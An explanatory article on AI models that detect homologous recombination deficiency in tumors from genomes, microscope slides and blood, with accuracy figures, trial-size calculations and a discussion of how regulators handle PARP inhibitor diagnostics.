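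Other measures fit the claim better. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 60 respond to platinum. An HRD test flags 20 patients, of whom 18 respond. A model trained on responses flags 46, of whom 40 respond. A higher share of the patients flagged by the test respond (90% versus 87%), but the model finds more of the 60 responders (67% versus 30%), so which one looks better depends on the measure.

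| Measure | HRD test | Response model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all predictions that are correct | 56% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Sensitivity (share of responders flagged) | 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who respond) | 90% | 87% | 1.0 |
| F1 score (combines sensitivity and precision) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| AUC above guessing (AUC minus 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.26 | 2.1 |

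Sensitivity is perhaps the most natural candidate. Patients can respond to platinum for reasons other than HRD, and an HRD test can't find those responders. If most responders don't have HRD, even a perfect HRD test would have a sensitivity below 50%, and a model trained on responses could double it. But sensitivity is only meaningful alongside precision, because flagging every patient would raise it to 100%.

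The claim could also refer to the F1 score or the area under the precision-recall curve, both of which can be low when few patients respond. Or NUS may have meant the improvement over guessing, or the drop in errors. A tool that goes from 60% correct to 80% makes half as many errors, and people sometimes call that twice as accurate.

Training a model on patients' responses to treatment could improve its predictions. HRDetect and CHORD learned to recognize BRCA loss, and their cutoffs are meant for that purpose. A model that learns from treated patients can find the combination of marks and the cutoff that best match how those patients responded. For example, it might learn to discount chromosome damage in lung tumors that don't respond, or to give weight to marks of other repair failures.

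Better use of the marks doesn't always improve predictions, though. Wu and colleagues cite research in which simple scores based on chromosome damage predicted platinum sensitivity about as well as more complex models using mutational signatures. If Pitt's team compared a fine-tuned HRD-Fuse with standard HRD tools, much of the gain may have come from the response data rather than the multiview design. Fine-tuning the other tools on the same patients would show how much, but NUS doesn't say whether the team did this.

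A model trained only on patients who received platinum may also learn to recognize a good prognosis rather than a response to platinum. The risk depends on how response is measured. A model that predicts survival could score well just by identifying slow-growing cancers. Tumors rarely shrink without treatment, so a model that predicts shrinkage must be picking up something about the drugs. But doctors often combine platinum with other drugs, such as gemcitabine, and the model could be predicting the response to those.

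## Can AI find the defect from microscope slides or blood instead?

AI can find signs of HRD in both, though usually less reliably than in a tumor's whole genome. Models that use slides mostly have AUCs between 0.6 and 0.85, and DirectHRD, a program that also works on blood samples, reached 0.87. HRDetect and CHORD, which use the whole genome, have mostly scored between 0.84 and 0.98.

Slides are appealing because they already exist. Angel (2026) notes in *AI predicts ovarian cancer treatment response* that a pathologist examines stained tumor tissue from every patient diagnosed with ovarian cancer. The usual dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, color cell nuclei blue or purple and most other material pink. A scanner can turn the slide into an image for AI without using more tissue.

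Sequencing uses up tissue. In *A Clinically Translatable Multimodal Deep Learning Model for HRD Detection*, Uttarwar, Khandare and colleagues (2026) also list frequent failures and long waits among its drawbacks, though some of them work for a company with its own slide model. Failures were common in PAOLA-1, where myChoice gave no usable result for more than a sixth of the patients. Alexandrov and colleagues, who developed a slide model called DeepHRD, note that testing rates are lowest among minority, rural and other underserved patients.

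Doctors can draw blood again as a tumor changes, and blood can carry DNA from tumors that are hard to biopsy. In a 2026 prostate cancer trial, *A Phase II Study of Berzosertib in Combination with Carboplatin*, researchers could test tumor tissue from only some of the patients but obtained DNA from the blood of 64 of the 65.

### How a slide model works

A scanned slide can take up gigabytes, too much for a neural network to analyze in one piece. Loeffler, El Nahhas and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of homologous recombination deficiency from routine histology*, used a common solution:

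1. Software cuts the image into square tiles about a quarter of a millimeter wide and adjusts their colors, so that slides from different laboratories look alike.
2. A neural network that has already trained on about 32,000 slides turns each tile into 2,048 numbers summarizing its appearance.
3. A much smaller network gives each tile an attention score, which determines how much the tile counts.
4. The model takes a weighted average of the tiles and converts it into one probability of HRD.

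If $h_k$ is the list of numbers for tile $k$ and $s_k$ is its attention score, the last two steps are

$$a_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad z=\sum_k a_k h_k,\qquad P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

The model learns $w$ and $b$ in training. Because the weights $a_k$ add up to 1, the total $w\cdot z+b$ is the weighted average of the individual tiles' values, $w\cdot h_k+b$, so each tile's value works as its evidence for or against HRD. Here is an invented slide with only three tiles.

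| Tile | Attention score | Weight | Evidence for HRD | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense tumor | 2 | 0.844 | 2 | 1.688 |
| Connective tissue | 0 | 0.114 | −1 | −0.114 |
| Fat | −1 | 0.042 | −1 | −0.042 |
| Total | | 1 | | 1.531 |

The probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.531})=0.82$. If every tile had counted equally, the evidence would have averaged zero and the probability would have been 0.5. High attention means only that a tile counts for a lot, so the dense tumor tile would have had the same weight if its evidence had been −2.

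Researchers label each patient's tumor as having HRD or not, but they don't label which tiles show it. Nobody could mark those tiles by hand, because pathologists don't know exactly what HRD looks like. Training therefore has to adjust the attention and the evidence together until the probabilities match the labels. These labels are easy to produce, but the model can learn to use anything on the slide that happens to correlate with HRD.

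### What the models pick up

Studies of the tissue features behind the predictions only partly agree. In breast cancer, *Biological insights and novel biomarker discovery through deep learning approaches* lists dead tissue, many immune cells, fibrous scarring within the tumor, and tumor cells with clear interiors. According to Wu, Zhang and colleagues' review of functional tests, DeepHRD's predictions also depended on dead tissue, as well as on inflammation and immune cells called macrophages.

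In Wang and colleagues' breast cancer model, the tiles that most influenced predictions had a median of 16 tumor cells when the model predicted HRD and one when it didn't. Connective tissue cells showed the reverse pattern, with medians of one and eight. The numbers of immune cells and dead cells didn't differ significantly. But these tiles came from the 20 slides with the most confident predictions in each group, so they are better evidence of which features the model uses than of how tumors with HRD usually look.

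The most detailed analysis is in *HRDPath* (Wu, Banda and colleagues, 2026), which examines an ovarian cancer model. Tumor cells with HRD had nuclei that were rounder, more tightly packed and more uniform in size. The differences were very small. In a random pair of slides, one with HRD and one without, the slide with HRD would have the rounder nuclei only about 57% of the time. A model using only such measurements had an AUC of 0.59 at best, so HRDPath must be using subtler patterns as well.

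Some of the features it uses may have little to do with DNA repair. Among the regions it gave high attention, fat was more typical of tumors without HRD. The omentum, a fatty sheet in the abdomen where ovarian cancer often spreads, supplied 24% of the slides from those tumors and 18% of the slides from tumors with HRD. The association could therefore be partly due to where the surgeon took the samples.

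### How accurate they are

In *Deep Learning Artificial Intelligence Predicts Homologous Recombination Deficiency and Platinum Response* (2024), Bergstrom and colleagues trained DeepHRD to detect HRD in slides of 1,008 breast and 459 ovarian cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They compared it with four molecular tests on another 349 breast and 141 ovarian cancers. Its AUC in breast cancer ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 across data sets. Among breast cancer patients on platinum, those it classified as having HRD went a median of 14.4 months before relapse or death, compared with 3.9 months for the others. The evidence in ovarian cancer was indirect. After platinum treatment, patients it classified as having HRD died at about half the rate of the others.

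Loeffler and Wang each led a study of many cancer types. The table lists AUCs for models trained and tested on the same cancer type within The Cancer Genome Atlas.

| Cancer | Loeffler and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Endometrial | 0.79 | – |
| Breast | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Sarcoma | – | 0.77 |
| Prostate | 0.76 | – |
| Stomach | – | 0.71 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Ovarian | 0.60 | – |
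| Pancreatic | 0.58 | – |
| Squamous lung | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The two studies agree closely, but they used many of the same patients and the same labels, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The prostate and pancreatic figures are also very uncertain, with margins of error of 0.22. When Loeffler and colleagues tested their models on a separate collection, the AUCs were higher: 0.93 for endometrial cancer, 0.81 for pancreatic cancer and 0.73 for lung adenocarcinoma. Models normally do worse on new data, and each group had only about 100 to 140 patients, so chance may have raised these scores.

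The labels are a bigger worry, because both teams counted a tumor as having HRD if its genomic instability score was at least 42, and TP53 loss can produce a high score without HRD. In the breast cancers Wang and colleagues studied, 77% of tumors with high scores had a TP53 mutation, compared with 23% of those with low scores. Among the tumors their model predicted to have high scores, 80% had a mutation. They take this similarity as support for the model, but a model that had only learned to recognize TP53 loss would produce much the same result. The predicted group also resembled the tumors that actually had high scores in its BRCA1 methylation, which is better evidence that the model detects some real HRD.

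HRD testing matters most in ovarian cancer, but slide models have performed poorly there. An earlier attempt to predict BRCA mutations from ovarian slides had AUCs of only 0.68 and 0.63, according to *Artificial intelligence for precision management of epithelial ovarian cancer*. HRDPath was designed to improve on this by combining several slides from each patient and using HRDetect results as labels, which are more specific than the instability score. Wu, Banda and colleagues had 720 slides from 152 patients. They trained the main model on 117 patients and tested it on 29.

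HRDPath's AUC was 0.846. It found nine of the 13 tumors with HRD and wrongly flagged one of the 16 without. These are good results for ovarian slides, but with only 13 tumors, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 42% to 87%. The comparison with other models is just as uncertain. A version of DeepHRD retrained on the same patients had an AUC of 0.827. Of the 208 possible pairs of one patient with HRD and one without, HRDPath ranked 176 correctly and DeepHRD ranked 172. DeepHRD also found one more tumor with HRD, but it wrongly flagged three more without.

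Wu, Banda and colleagues also tested several designs on the same 29 patients and got AUCs from 0.745 to 0.846. If they chose the final design partly because it scored highest on these patients, the 0.846 is probably a little too high.

Using more slides seemed to help. With six or more per patient, HRDPath had a sensitivity of 91% and no false alarms, but that analysis included all 152 patients, and the main model had trained on most of them. Using several slides is still sensible because a tumor can look different from one place to another, and three slides were clearly better than one.

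HRDPath was most accurate for tumors with BRCA1 methylation. It was least accurate for tumors with HRD but no BRCA mutation or methylation, where doctors most need another test.

### Slides as a first screen

*Multimodal deep learning model for predicting homologous recombination deficiency in prostate cancer* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines slides with clinical records and MRI scans. The team used data from 486 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas and 210 from three Chinese hospitals. Slides alone gave an AUC of 0.815, MRI alone 0.833, and the combination 0.900. Only small groups of patients had every kind of data, so Deng and colleagues call the MRI and combined results exploratory. The gain from MRI could easily shrink in a larger study.

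They propose using the model to choose which patients should get a genetic test, which doesn't require very high accuracy. A model with an AUC of 0.815, set to catch 90% of tumors with HRD, would typically flag about half of those without it. Suppose 1,000 patients have a cancer in which 10% of tumors have HRD. The model would flag 90 patients with HRD and about 450 without it. Testing only those patients would save about 460 tests but miss ten patients with HRD. If half of the tumors had HRD, as in some groups of ovarian cancer patients, the same model would save only about 300 tests and miss 50 patients. Screening with slides therefore makes most sense where HRD is uncommon and testing everyone is too expensive. In ovarian cancer, it would be hard to justify unless the alternative was no test.

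### Predicting the response directly

Instead of predicting HRD, a slide model can learn from how patients did on treatment, as the fine-tuned version of HRD-Fuse does. One such model, PathoRiCH, predicts the response to platinum in ovarian cancer. According to *Artificial intelligence in ovarian cancer prevention and control*, combining PathoRiCH with BRCA and HRD results improved the separation of high-risk from low-risk patients. This is some evidence that slides contain information that DNA tests don't.

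On 30 November 2026, the day before NUS announced HRD-Fuse, the University of British Columbia announced a model that predicts how patients with high-grade serous ovarian cancer, the most common type, will respond to PARP inhibitors. RexMolón's *IA y cáncer de ovario* (2026) calls the model COPILOT 2.0. In a Russian article for Medical Insider, Khusainov (2026) reports that the project used slides and records from more than 3,700 patients and that the model isn't yet approved for use in practice.

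The most relevant test involved 118 patients who had taken niraparib after chemotherapy. COPILOT 2.0 used only their slides to divide them into two groups, and the time before the cancer progressed differed significantly between the groups. But all of the patients took niraparib, so the model may be predicting only their general prognosis, not how much they benefit from the drug. Xinhua's *AI could predict ovarian cancer treatment outcomes* (2026) reports that the model also predicted overall survival in large independent groups of patients, which makes it more likely that the model is at least partly detecting a better general prognosis.

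A randomized trial is better for training such a model because some of its patients didn't get the drug. Frenel, Heudel and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment-aware deep learning enables counterfactual prediction of individual benefit from PARP inhibitors*, used slides from PAOLA-1. Their model estimates how a patient would do with and without olaparib, and the difference is the predicted benefit. Scattered clusters of immune cells within the tumor seemed to be associated with a larger benefit. Frenel and colleagues say the model still needs testing on patients from outside the trial. Its estimates are for olaparib combined with bevacizumab, not olaparib alone.

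### Do slides reveal patients whom DNA tests miss?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues report that DeepHRD identified 1.8 to 3.1 times as many patients with HRD as molecular tests did. They suggest that the molecular tests may miss people who would benefit from PARP inhibitors. This is possible, because the RECAP test also found repair defects in tumors that CHORD classified as repair-proficient. But a slide model can also flag more patients because its cutoff is lenient.

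The longer survival of the patients whom DeepHRD flagged doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a DNA test flags 20 of 100 patients, and those 20 go an average of 16 months without a relapse, compared with six months for the other 80. A slide model flags the same 20 and another 30 who are no different from the rest. The 50 flagged patients average

$$\frac{20\times 16+30\times 6}{50}=10 \text{ months}$$

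while the 50 others average six. The slide model separates the patients well and flags 2.5 times as many as the DNA test, yet none of the additional patients do any better. To support the suggestion, researchers would have to compare patients who are positive only on the slide model with patients who are negative on both tests, and preferably do so in a randomized trial.

HRDPath provides a limited check of this. If slides revealed sensitivity to platinum that HRDetect missed, patients for whom the two disagreed should have responded differently from what their HRDetect results implied. Wu, Banda and colleagues found no significant association between these disagreements and response to platinum, but there were few such patients, so the study could have missed a real effect.

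Angel gives the failure of molecular tests to capture a tumor's current sensitivity as a reason to use slides. But DeepHRD and HRDPath learned from DNA-based labels, so training penalized them whenever they disagreed with the DNA. Such a model could still be right in some of those cases, for instance if it recognized the typical look of HRD in a tumor with a poor DNA sample, but there is no particular reason to expect it to recognize a tumor that has regained repair. Only models trained on treatment results, such as COPILOT 2.0, have had a chance to learn current sensitivity. Even they often have to use a slide from the time of diagnosis, which can be as out of date as a DNA sample.

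### Tumor DNA in blood

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. In a patient with cancer, some of these pieces come from the tumor. Their share of the total, called the tumor fraction, is often very low, which makes the usual whole-genome programs hard to apply.

Suppose a laboratory reads each position in the genome 30 times and the tumor fraction is 1%. A mutation on one of the tumor's two copies of a chromosome will be in 0.5% of the pieces, so the laboratory will see it 0.15 times on average. Most mutations won't appear, and the rest will usually appear only once, which could be a sequencing error. But if the tumor has 300 microhomology deletions, they should appear about 45 times in total. Sequencing machines misread single letters far more often than they skip several letters between two matching stretches, so those 45 readings can stand out from the errors even though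 no individual deletion is certain.

This is probably why DirectHRD, which Liu (2025) describes in *DirectHRD enables sensitive scar-based classification of homologous recombination deficiency*, uses only small deletions with microhomology and their signatures, while HRD-Fuse combines four classes of DNA change. Liu's team tested DirectHRD on 501 tumor samples and 90 blood samples from patients with breast, ovarian, prostate or pancreatic cancer. In the tumor samples, it detected every case of HRD with a false-positive rate below 10%. In the blood samples, its AUC was 0.87, and it could detect HRD at tumor fractions as low as 1%, about a tenth of what other methods needed, although it doesn't find every case at that level.

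DirectHRD relies on one kind of mark, so it doesn't count the short duplications that distinguish BRCA1 loss from BRCA2 loss. It may also be more easily misled by earlier radiotherapy, because it doesn't check for the substitutions typical of HRD.

In the prostate cancer trial, all the patients received carboplatin, along with either docetaxel or berzosertib, a drug that blocks part of the cell's response to DNA damage. The researchers ran DirectHRD on blood samples taken from 62 patients before treatment. Cancer took no longer to progress in patients with HRD than in those without it. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference, and docetaxel may have helped patients whether or not their tumors had HRD.

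Repeated blood samples are also of limited use for DirectHRD, because the deletions remain even if the tumor regains homologous recombination. But a laboratory can find a reversion mutation in blood if it sequences the repair gene itself deeply enough. In the prostate trial, blood samples contained almost all the repair-gene mutations the researchers had found in tissue.

### Compared with whole genomes

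| | Slide models | DirectHRD on blood | HRDetect and CHORD on tumor tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Shape and arrangement of cells | Microhomology deletions | Several classes of mutation |
| New material needed | None | Blood and normal DNA | Tumor DNA and normal DNA |
| Main expense | Scanner and computing | Whole-genome sequencing | Whole-genome sequencing |
| Typical cause of failure | Unfamiliar stains or scanners | Too little tumor DNA | Poor tissue or different software |

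Slides are the cheapest option by far, and the fastest once a hospital has a scanner. DirectHRD spares the patient a biopsy but still needs whole-genome sequencing, the expense that has kept HRDetect out of routine care. Of the three inputs, only a whole genome can clearly show all the DNA marks of HRD and, often, the mutation that caused it.

Slide models are also the most vulnerable to differences between hospitals, because laboratories cut and stain tissue differently and scanners reproduce colors differently. Wang and colleagues tested this by training models on lung adenocarcinomas from one public collection and testing them on another. A model first trained on breast cancer and then fine-tuned on lung cancer had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for one trained from scratch. When they swapped the two collections, the fine-tuned model did better, with 0.69 against 0.63. Fine-tuning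 had helped within each collection, but across collections its benefit depended on which slides the model learned from.

Wu, Banda and colleagues adapted HRDPath to slides from elsewhere by fine-tuning it on one or two examples from each group. It then reached an AUC of up to 0.823, and matching the slides' colors helped considerably. One of the two outside collections had 88 patients with HRD and only five without, so it provides very little evidence about false alarms. A hospital could easily provide a couple of slides, but it would first need reliable HRD results for those patients.

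CHORD's sensitivity to differences in software is a similar weakness but is easier to fix. Researchers can reanalyze the original sequencing data, whereas a hospital with badly stained slides may have to go back to the tissue.

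## What must be shown before HRD-Fuse could guide treatment?

HRD-Fuse would have to give consistent results for the same tumor, make correct predictions in new patients, and lead to treatment choices that help those patients. NUS says Pitt's team is exploring a prospective validation study with doctors at local hospitals, a step towards building the model into hospitals' whole-genome sequencing workflows. The team also plans to apply the multiview design to other clinical predictions and to combine whole genomes with other patient data, and each new use would need its own evidence.

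### Validity and utility

Analytical validity means that a test gives the same answer for the same sample. The team could check this by splitting tumor samples between laboratories, sequencing each part and comparing the results.

Clinical validity means that the model's result matches the patient's disease. The team would have to finalize the model and its cutoff, then test it on patients whose data were not used to develop it. Because HRD has no reference standard, they would need to compare the results with proven gene loss, methylation and functional tests. Platinum response is easier to check, because doctors can measure whether a tumor shrinks. The team could do all of this in a study at local hospitals.

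Clinical utility means that patients do better when doctors use the test. A test can have good clinical validity without it, and a study that only follows patients on whatever treatment their doctors choose can't establish it. The history of PARP inhibitors in ovarian cancer shows why proof of benefit to patients matters. According to *Overall Survival and the Evolving Benefit-Risk Assessment for Poly (ADP-ribose) Polymerase Inhibitors* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved six uses of these drugs in advanced ovarian cancer between 2014 and 2019. All six had been withdrawn or narrowed by the end of 2023, after four randomized trials suggested that the drugs might shorten patients' lives.

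Some of those uses were for patients with BRCA mutations or HRD. In *Clinical Applications of PARP Inhibitors in Breast, Ovarian, and Prostate Cancer*, Linville, Canzoniero and colleagues (2026) explain that two of the trials compared a PARP inhibitor with chemotherapy in patients who had already received several treatments. Chemotherapy may have been the better choice for these patients even if the gene tests were right about their tumors.

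### Preserved tissue and low tumor content

Hospitals usually preserve tumor tissue in formalin and embed it in wax, which breaks up the DNA. Freezing the tissue preserves the DNA better, but a hospital has to do this soon after surgery and keep the tissue cold.

Nguyen Hoang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Combination of BRCA deep targeted sequencing and shallow whole genome sequencing*, show how much preserved tissue can vary. They tested ovarian tumors from 77 patients in Vietnam with a low-depth HRD test from Gene Solutions, which employs some of them. The test gave a result for 95% of the samples, while a competing test gave one for only 72% of those it was tried on. Poor DNA was the main reason for failure. In one tumor with poor DNA, the competing test failed, the Gene Solutions test was barely positive, and two other tests were negative.

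Better laboratory methods can rescue some samples. The researchers prepared DNA from another 20 preserved samples in two ways. The standard method gave adequate BRCA sequencing for none of them, but a kit designed for preserved tissue did for 17.

HRD-Fuse probably needs higher-quality DNA than the Vietnamese test. That test uses low-depth sequencing to measure only large copy-number changes, which can still be detected in fairly damaged DNA. HRD-Fuse also uses small mutations and structural variants, which are more easily obscured by damage. HRDetect still identified one BRCA1-deficient tumor after formalin had hidden its SBS3 signature, but a single tumor can't show how often this would work.

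Normal tissue in the sample dilutes the tumor's mutations, as healthy DNA does in blood. If only 10% of the sample is tumor, a laboratory that reads each position 40 times will see a typical mutation about twice, which is hard to distinguish from sequencing errors.

Nguyen Hoang and colleagues used a computer to mix tumor and normal sequencing data in different proportions. Scores for two tumors stayed stable down to 20% tumor DNA, but a tumor with a score near the cutoff needed 30%, so they made 30% the minimum for the test. Pitt's team would have to find a minimum for HRD-Fuse in the same way and report how many patients' samples fall below it, because a test that works well only on the best samples will help fewer patients than its accuracy suggests.

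### Software and reference materials

Software can change a result even when the sequencing data stay the same. Nguyen Hoang and colleagues modified a published program to handle noisy samples better, partly by counting DNA in larger blocks. Their score then explained 83% of the variation in another company's instability score ($R^2$), up from 63%. CHORD is similarly sensitive to software. A hospital that wants to use HRD-Fuse would therefore need to use the same mutation-calling software as Pitt's team or show that its own gives equivalent results.

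Laboratories can check this with reference materials, which are DNA samples with known properties. In *Evaluative Methodology for HRD Testing*, Jia, Liu and colleagues made a set for China's HRD Harmonization Project from ten cancer cell lines: six lung, three breast and one melanoma. They mixed DNA from each line, in several proportions, with normal DNA from the same patient. The cell lines' genomic instability scores ranged from 11 to 96, so laboratories can use them to check cutoffs well above or below the usual 42.

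Scores from four commercial panel tests agreed fairly well with the reference scores, at 0.81 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But only two of the tests agreed closely with myChoice on which samples had HRD. Jia and colleagues compared the copy-number changes that different methods found and saw almost no reproducibility in samples with little tumor DNA. Whole genomes gave more consistent results than panels, but less consistent results than exomes with extra markers.

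These materials could test only part of HRD-Fuse. The reference data cover copy-number changes, and the researchers left out regions where the methods disagreed too much, which are probably where laboratories most need help. An older international project also has reference data for substitutions, small insertions and deletions, and structural variants, but its matched tumor and normal DNA comes from a single breast cancer patient. Laboratories can use one tumor to check whether software finds mutations correctly, but not whether HRD-Fuse correctly classifies tumors as above or below a cutoff. DNA from cell lines is also cleaner than DNA from preserved tissue.

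### Time, cost and access

Inci and colleagues found that the FoundationOne CDx panel test took an average of 14 days from order to report at the hospital in Zurich, with a range of five to 39 days. Laboratory work took eight of the 14 days. Whole-genome sequencing involves the same steps but with far more data to produce and analyze, so a hospital new to it is unlikely to deliver results faster.

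The amount of sequencing gives some idea of the cost. The Vietnamese low-depth test reads each position in the genome once or twice, while the genomes used to develop HRDetect were read 30 to 40 times per position. That is at least 15 times as much sequencing for the tumor alone, and the laboratory must also sequence the patient's normal DNA. Sequencing has become much cheaper, but hospitals also have to pay for storage, computing and specialists who can interpret the results. Running HRD-Fuse should add little cost at a hospital that already sequences whole genomes. For other hospitals, the model is a weak reason to start whole-genome sequencing until there is evidence that it improves treatment.

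Nguyen Hoang and colleagues write that most ovarian cancer patients in developing countries can't get or afford any HRD test. The lack of testing also leaves gaps in the research. Their study was the first to measure how common HRD is among Vietnamese patients with ovarian cancer, and it had usable results from only 73 people, 55% of whom had HRD.

HRD-Fuse's accuracy could vary with patients' ancestry, although failed repair probably leaves much the same marks in everyone because the repair machinery is the same. A laboratory without a patient's normal DNA relies on databases to recognize inherited variants, and is more likely to mistake these for tumor mutations if the patient comes from a poorly studied population. Causes of HRD and exposures such as smoking can also vary between populations. NUS doesn't give the ancestries of the patients in HRD-Fuse's data. A study in Singapore's hospitals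 could include many patients of Chinese, Malay and Indian ancestry, and should report accuracy for each group.

### A trial that could show a benefit

Metastatic pancreatic cancer would be a good setting for testing HRD-Fuse's clinical utility. Doctors often test these patients for inherited BRCA mutations, but genome-wide HRD testing isn't routine. An HRD result could also inform the choice between two common first treatments, one with a platinum drug (FOLFIRINOX, which contains oxaliplatin) and one without (gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel). In lung cancer, so many patients already get platinum that a positive result often wouldn't change their treatment.

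The trial would leave out patients with known BRCA mutations, since doctors already prefer platinum for them. It would assign everyone else to one of the two treatments at random and sequence all the tumors. If HRD-Fuse predicts who benefits from platinum, platinum's advantage should be larger in patients with a positive result. Treatment wouldn't depend on the result, so patients could start at once without waiting for sequencing.

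Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio $h$ between two equal groups, researchers need about

$$D=\frac{4(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln h)^2}$$

events, here meaning that the cancer progresses or the patient dies. Suppose platinum halves the rate of these events in HRD-positive patients, so $h$ is 0.5. Then $D$ is about 65. If 80% of patients have had an event by the time of the analysis, the trial needs 82 HRD-positive patients. If HRD-Fuse flags 5% of those without a BRCA mutation, the researchers must enroll about 1,640 people. They would need more to replace failed samples, which could be common because pancreatic tumors contain a lot of connective tissue.

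Showing that HRD-Fuse is better than CHORD would be harder still. The researchers could run both programs on the same genomes, but if only 2% of patients were positive on HRD-Fuse alone, the trial would include just 33 such patients, with about 26 events among them. Even if platinum halved their rate of events, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio would run from about 0.23 to 1.08, so the result would still be compatible with no benefit. The trial would need about 4,100 patients to have the same 80% chance of detecting that effect in this group.

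A trial that randomized patients to have the test or not would need around 100,000 events. With 5% of patients testing positive, and half of those likely to get platinum anyway, the test would change treatment for only one patient in 40. The average benefit would therefore be about 40 times smaller than the benefit to patients whose treatment changed, and the number of events needed grows with the square of that factor.

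A cheaper first step is to sequence stored tumors from a finished trial that compared platinum with another drug, such as the TNT trial in breast cancer. This could provide strong evidence if enough samples remain, although most would be preserved tissue. A good result in breast cancer also wouldn't establish that HRD-Fuse works in pancreatic cancer.

### What a positive result can lead to

A positive result is useful only if the patient can get a suitable treatment. The table lists the main US uses of PARP inhibitors. It is based mostly on Linville and colleagues and on Guideline Central's *olaparib (Lynparza) Drug Information*, a copy of the official US label.

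| Cancer | PARP inhibitor | Test result required |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian, after response to first platinum treatment | Olaparib alone | BRCA mutation |
| Same | Olaparib with bevacizumab, or niraparib alone | BRCA mutation or genomic instability |
| Ovarian, relapsed, after response to platinum | Olaparib | BRCA mutation |
| Breast, HER2-negative | Olaparib or talazoparib | Inherited BRCA mutation |
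| Pancreatic, metastatic, stable after at least 16 weeks of platinum | Olaparib | Inherited BRCA mutation |
| Prostate, metastatic | Several, alone or with hormone treatment | Mutation in BRCA or, for some uses, another repair gene |

Ovarian cancer is the only cancer in which patients can qualify for a PARP inhibitor because of damage across the genome, without a mutation in a repair gene. HRD-Fuse is meant to find patients with other cancers and no BRCA mutation, and most of them don't qualify for any of these drugs. The FDA's newest approval, on 26 October 2026, was for talazoparib with the hormone blocker enzalutamide in an earlier stage of metastatic prostate cancer, and it also requires a repair-gene mutation.

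Rules in Europe are looser for ovarian cancer. Niraparib's British license covers patients whatever their BRCA or HRD status, according to GSK's *The only 1L maintenance monotherapy assessed in two phase III clinical trials*. The German patient leaflet, Rote Liste Service's *Gebrauchsinformation* (2026), lists a response to platinum as a condition and doesn't mention HRD. Pinching (2026) reports in *Sepalna approved in Europe for ovarian cancer* that on 12 November 2026 the European Commission approved another PARP inhibitor, senaparib, for patients whose advanced ovarian cancer has responded to platinum. Patients don't need a positive HRD result to receive these drugs, but the result can help them judge how much they are likely to gain.

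A patient whose cancer falls outside the approved uses may still be able to join a trial. *The Knowledge Connector decision support system for multiomics-based precision oncology* (Hübschmann, Kreutzfeldt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 43-year-old woman in a German program that sequences advanced cancers. Her tumor, an undifferentiated thyroid cancer, unexpectedly showed signs of HRD, and her doctors had her screened for a trial of a drug combination that included olaparib. Doctors can also prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, but insurers may refuse to pay.

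Platinum is already a standard treatment for many cancers, and doctors can prescribe it without an HRD result. HRD-Fuse's platinum predictions could therefore affect treatment sooner than its HRD results, especially where doctors are choosing between two reasonable drugs.

### The harm of a wrong result

A false positive can expose a patient to the side effects of a drug that doesn't help. According to Guideline Central, 60% of patients on olaparib alone had nausea, 55% had fatigue and 36% had anemia. In two prostate cancer trials, 8% of patients on olaparib had blood clots in their veins, compared with 2.5% of the other patients.

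The most feared side effect is a second cancer, in the blood or bone marrow. It occurred in 26 of 2,219 patients who took olaparib (1.2%), and 14 of the 26 died. All had previously had platinum or another treatment that damages DNA, so olaparib didn't necessarily cause every case. In patients with relapsed ovarian cancer, the rate was 8% on olaparib and 4% on placebo. Among HRD-positive patients in PAOLA-1, it was slightly lower with olaparib (1.6%) than without it (2.3%), a difference of only a few cases. The risk seems to be greatest in patients who have already had a lot of chemotherapy.

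Missing out on a better treatment can do more damage than a drug's side effects. In the earlier example of 10,000 tumors with a 1% rate of HRD, the program wrongly flagged 198. If all 198 patients took olaparib, two or three would develop blood cancer at a rate of 1.2%. But all 198 could lose time on a drug that doesn't work for them, and those with fast-growing cancers may not be able to try another treatment.

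If the test gives a false negative, doctors don't offer the patient an effective drug. Judging by PAOLA-1, if a test missed 100 ovarian cancer patients with HRD but no BRCA mutation, about 26 more of them would relapse or die within five years than if they had taken olaparib. A false negative could be worse where platinum is standard, because doctors might withhold platinum they would otherwise have given.

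The best cutoff therefore depends on the decision. If $p$ is the chance that a positive result is right, $B$ is the benefit of treating a patient who has HRD and $H$ is the harm of treating one who doesn't, treatment is worthwhile on average when

$$p>\frac{H}{B+H}$$

If the benefit is three times the harm, $p$ only has to exceed 25%, but if benefit and harm are equal, it has to exceed 50%. In the same example, 32% of positive results were correct, which would justify treatment in the first case but not in the second. A single cutoff for all cancers and both kinds of drug would be hard to defend.

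### How regulators treat such a test

The FDA defines a companion diagnostic as a test that provides information essential for using a particular treatment safely and effectively. Its list of authorized tests gives each test's cancer, sample type, drug and biomarker. The olaparib label instructs doctors to use an authorized test to choose patients. US laboratories can offer their own tests without FDA authorization, but a positive HRD-Fuse result alone wouldn't meet the label's requirement.

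Niraparib shows what authorization involves. When the FDA limited the drug's first-line use to HRD-positive ovarian cancer in June 2025, its manufacturer, GSK, committed to validating a test with clinical trial data, according to a March 2026 FDA letter. The FDA authorized myChoice for this purpose in March 2026, based on the test's performance in the PRIMA trial, according to *FDA Approves Companion Diagnostic for Niraparib in Advanced Ovarian Cancer* (Cortese, 2026). HRD-Fuse could follow the same route in ovarian cancer if Pitt's team could sequence enough stored tumors from a trial like PRIMA. Most other cancers have no successful PARP inhibitor trial in HRD-positive patients that the team could use.

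The FDA sometimes approves a drug for any solid tumor with a particular biomarker. For example, its list of companion diagnostics includes tests that select patients for the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab by the number of mutations in the tumor, whatever the organ. HRD-Fuse would suit a PARP inhibitor approved this way, but someone would first have to show that the drug works in many types of HRD-positive tumors.

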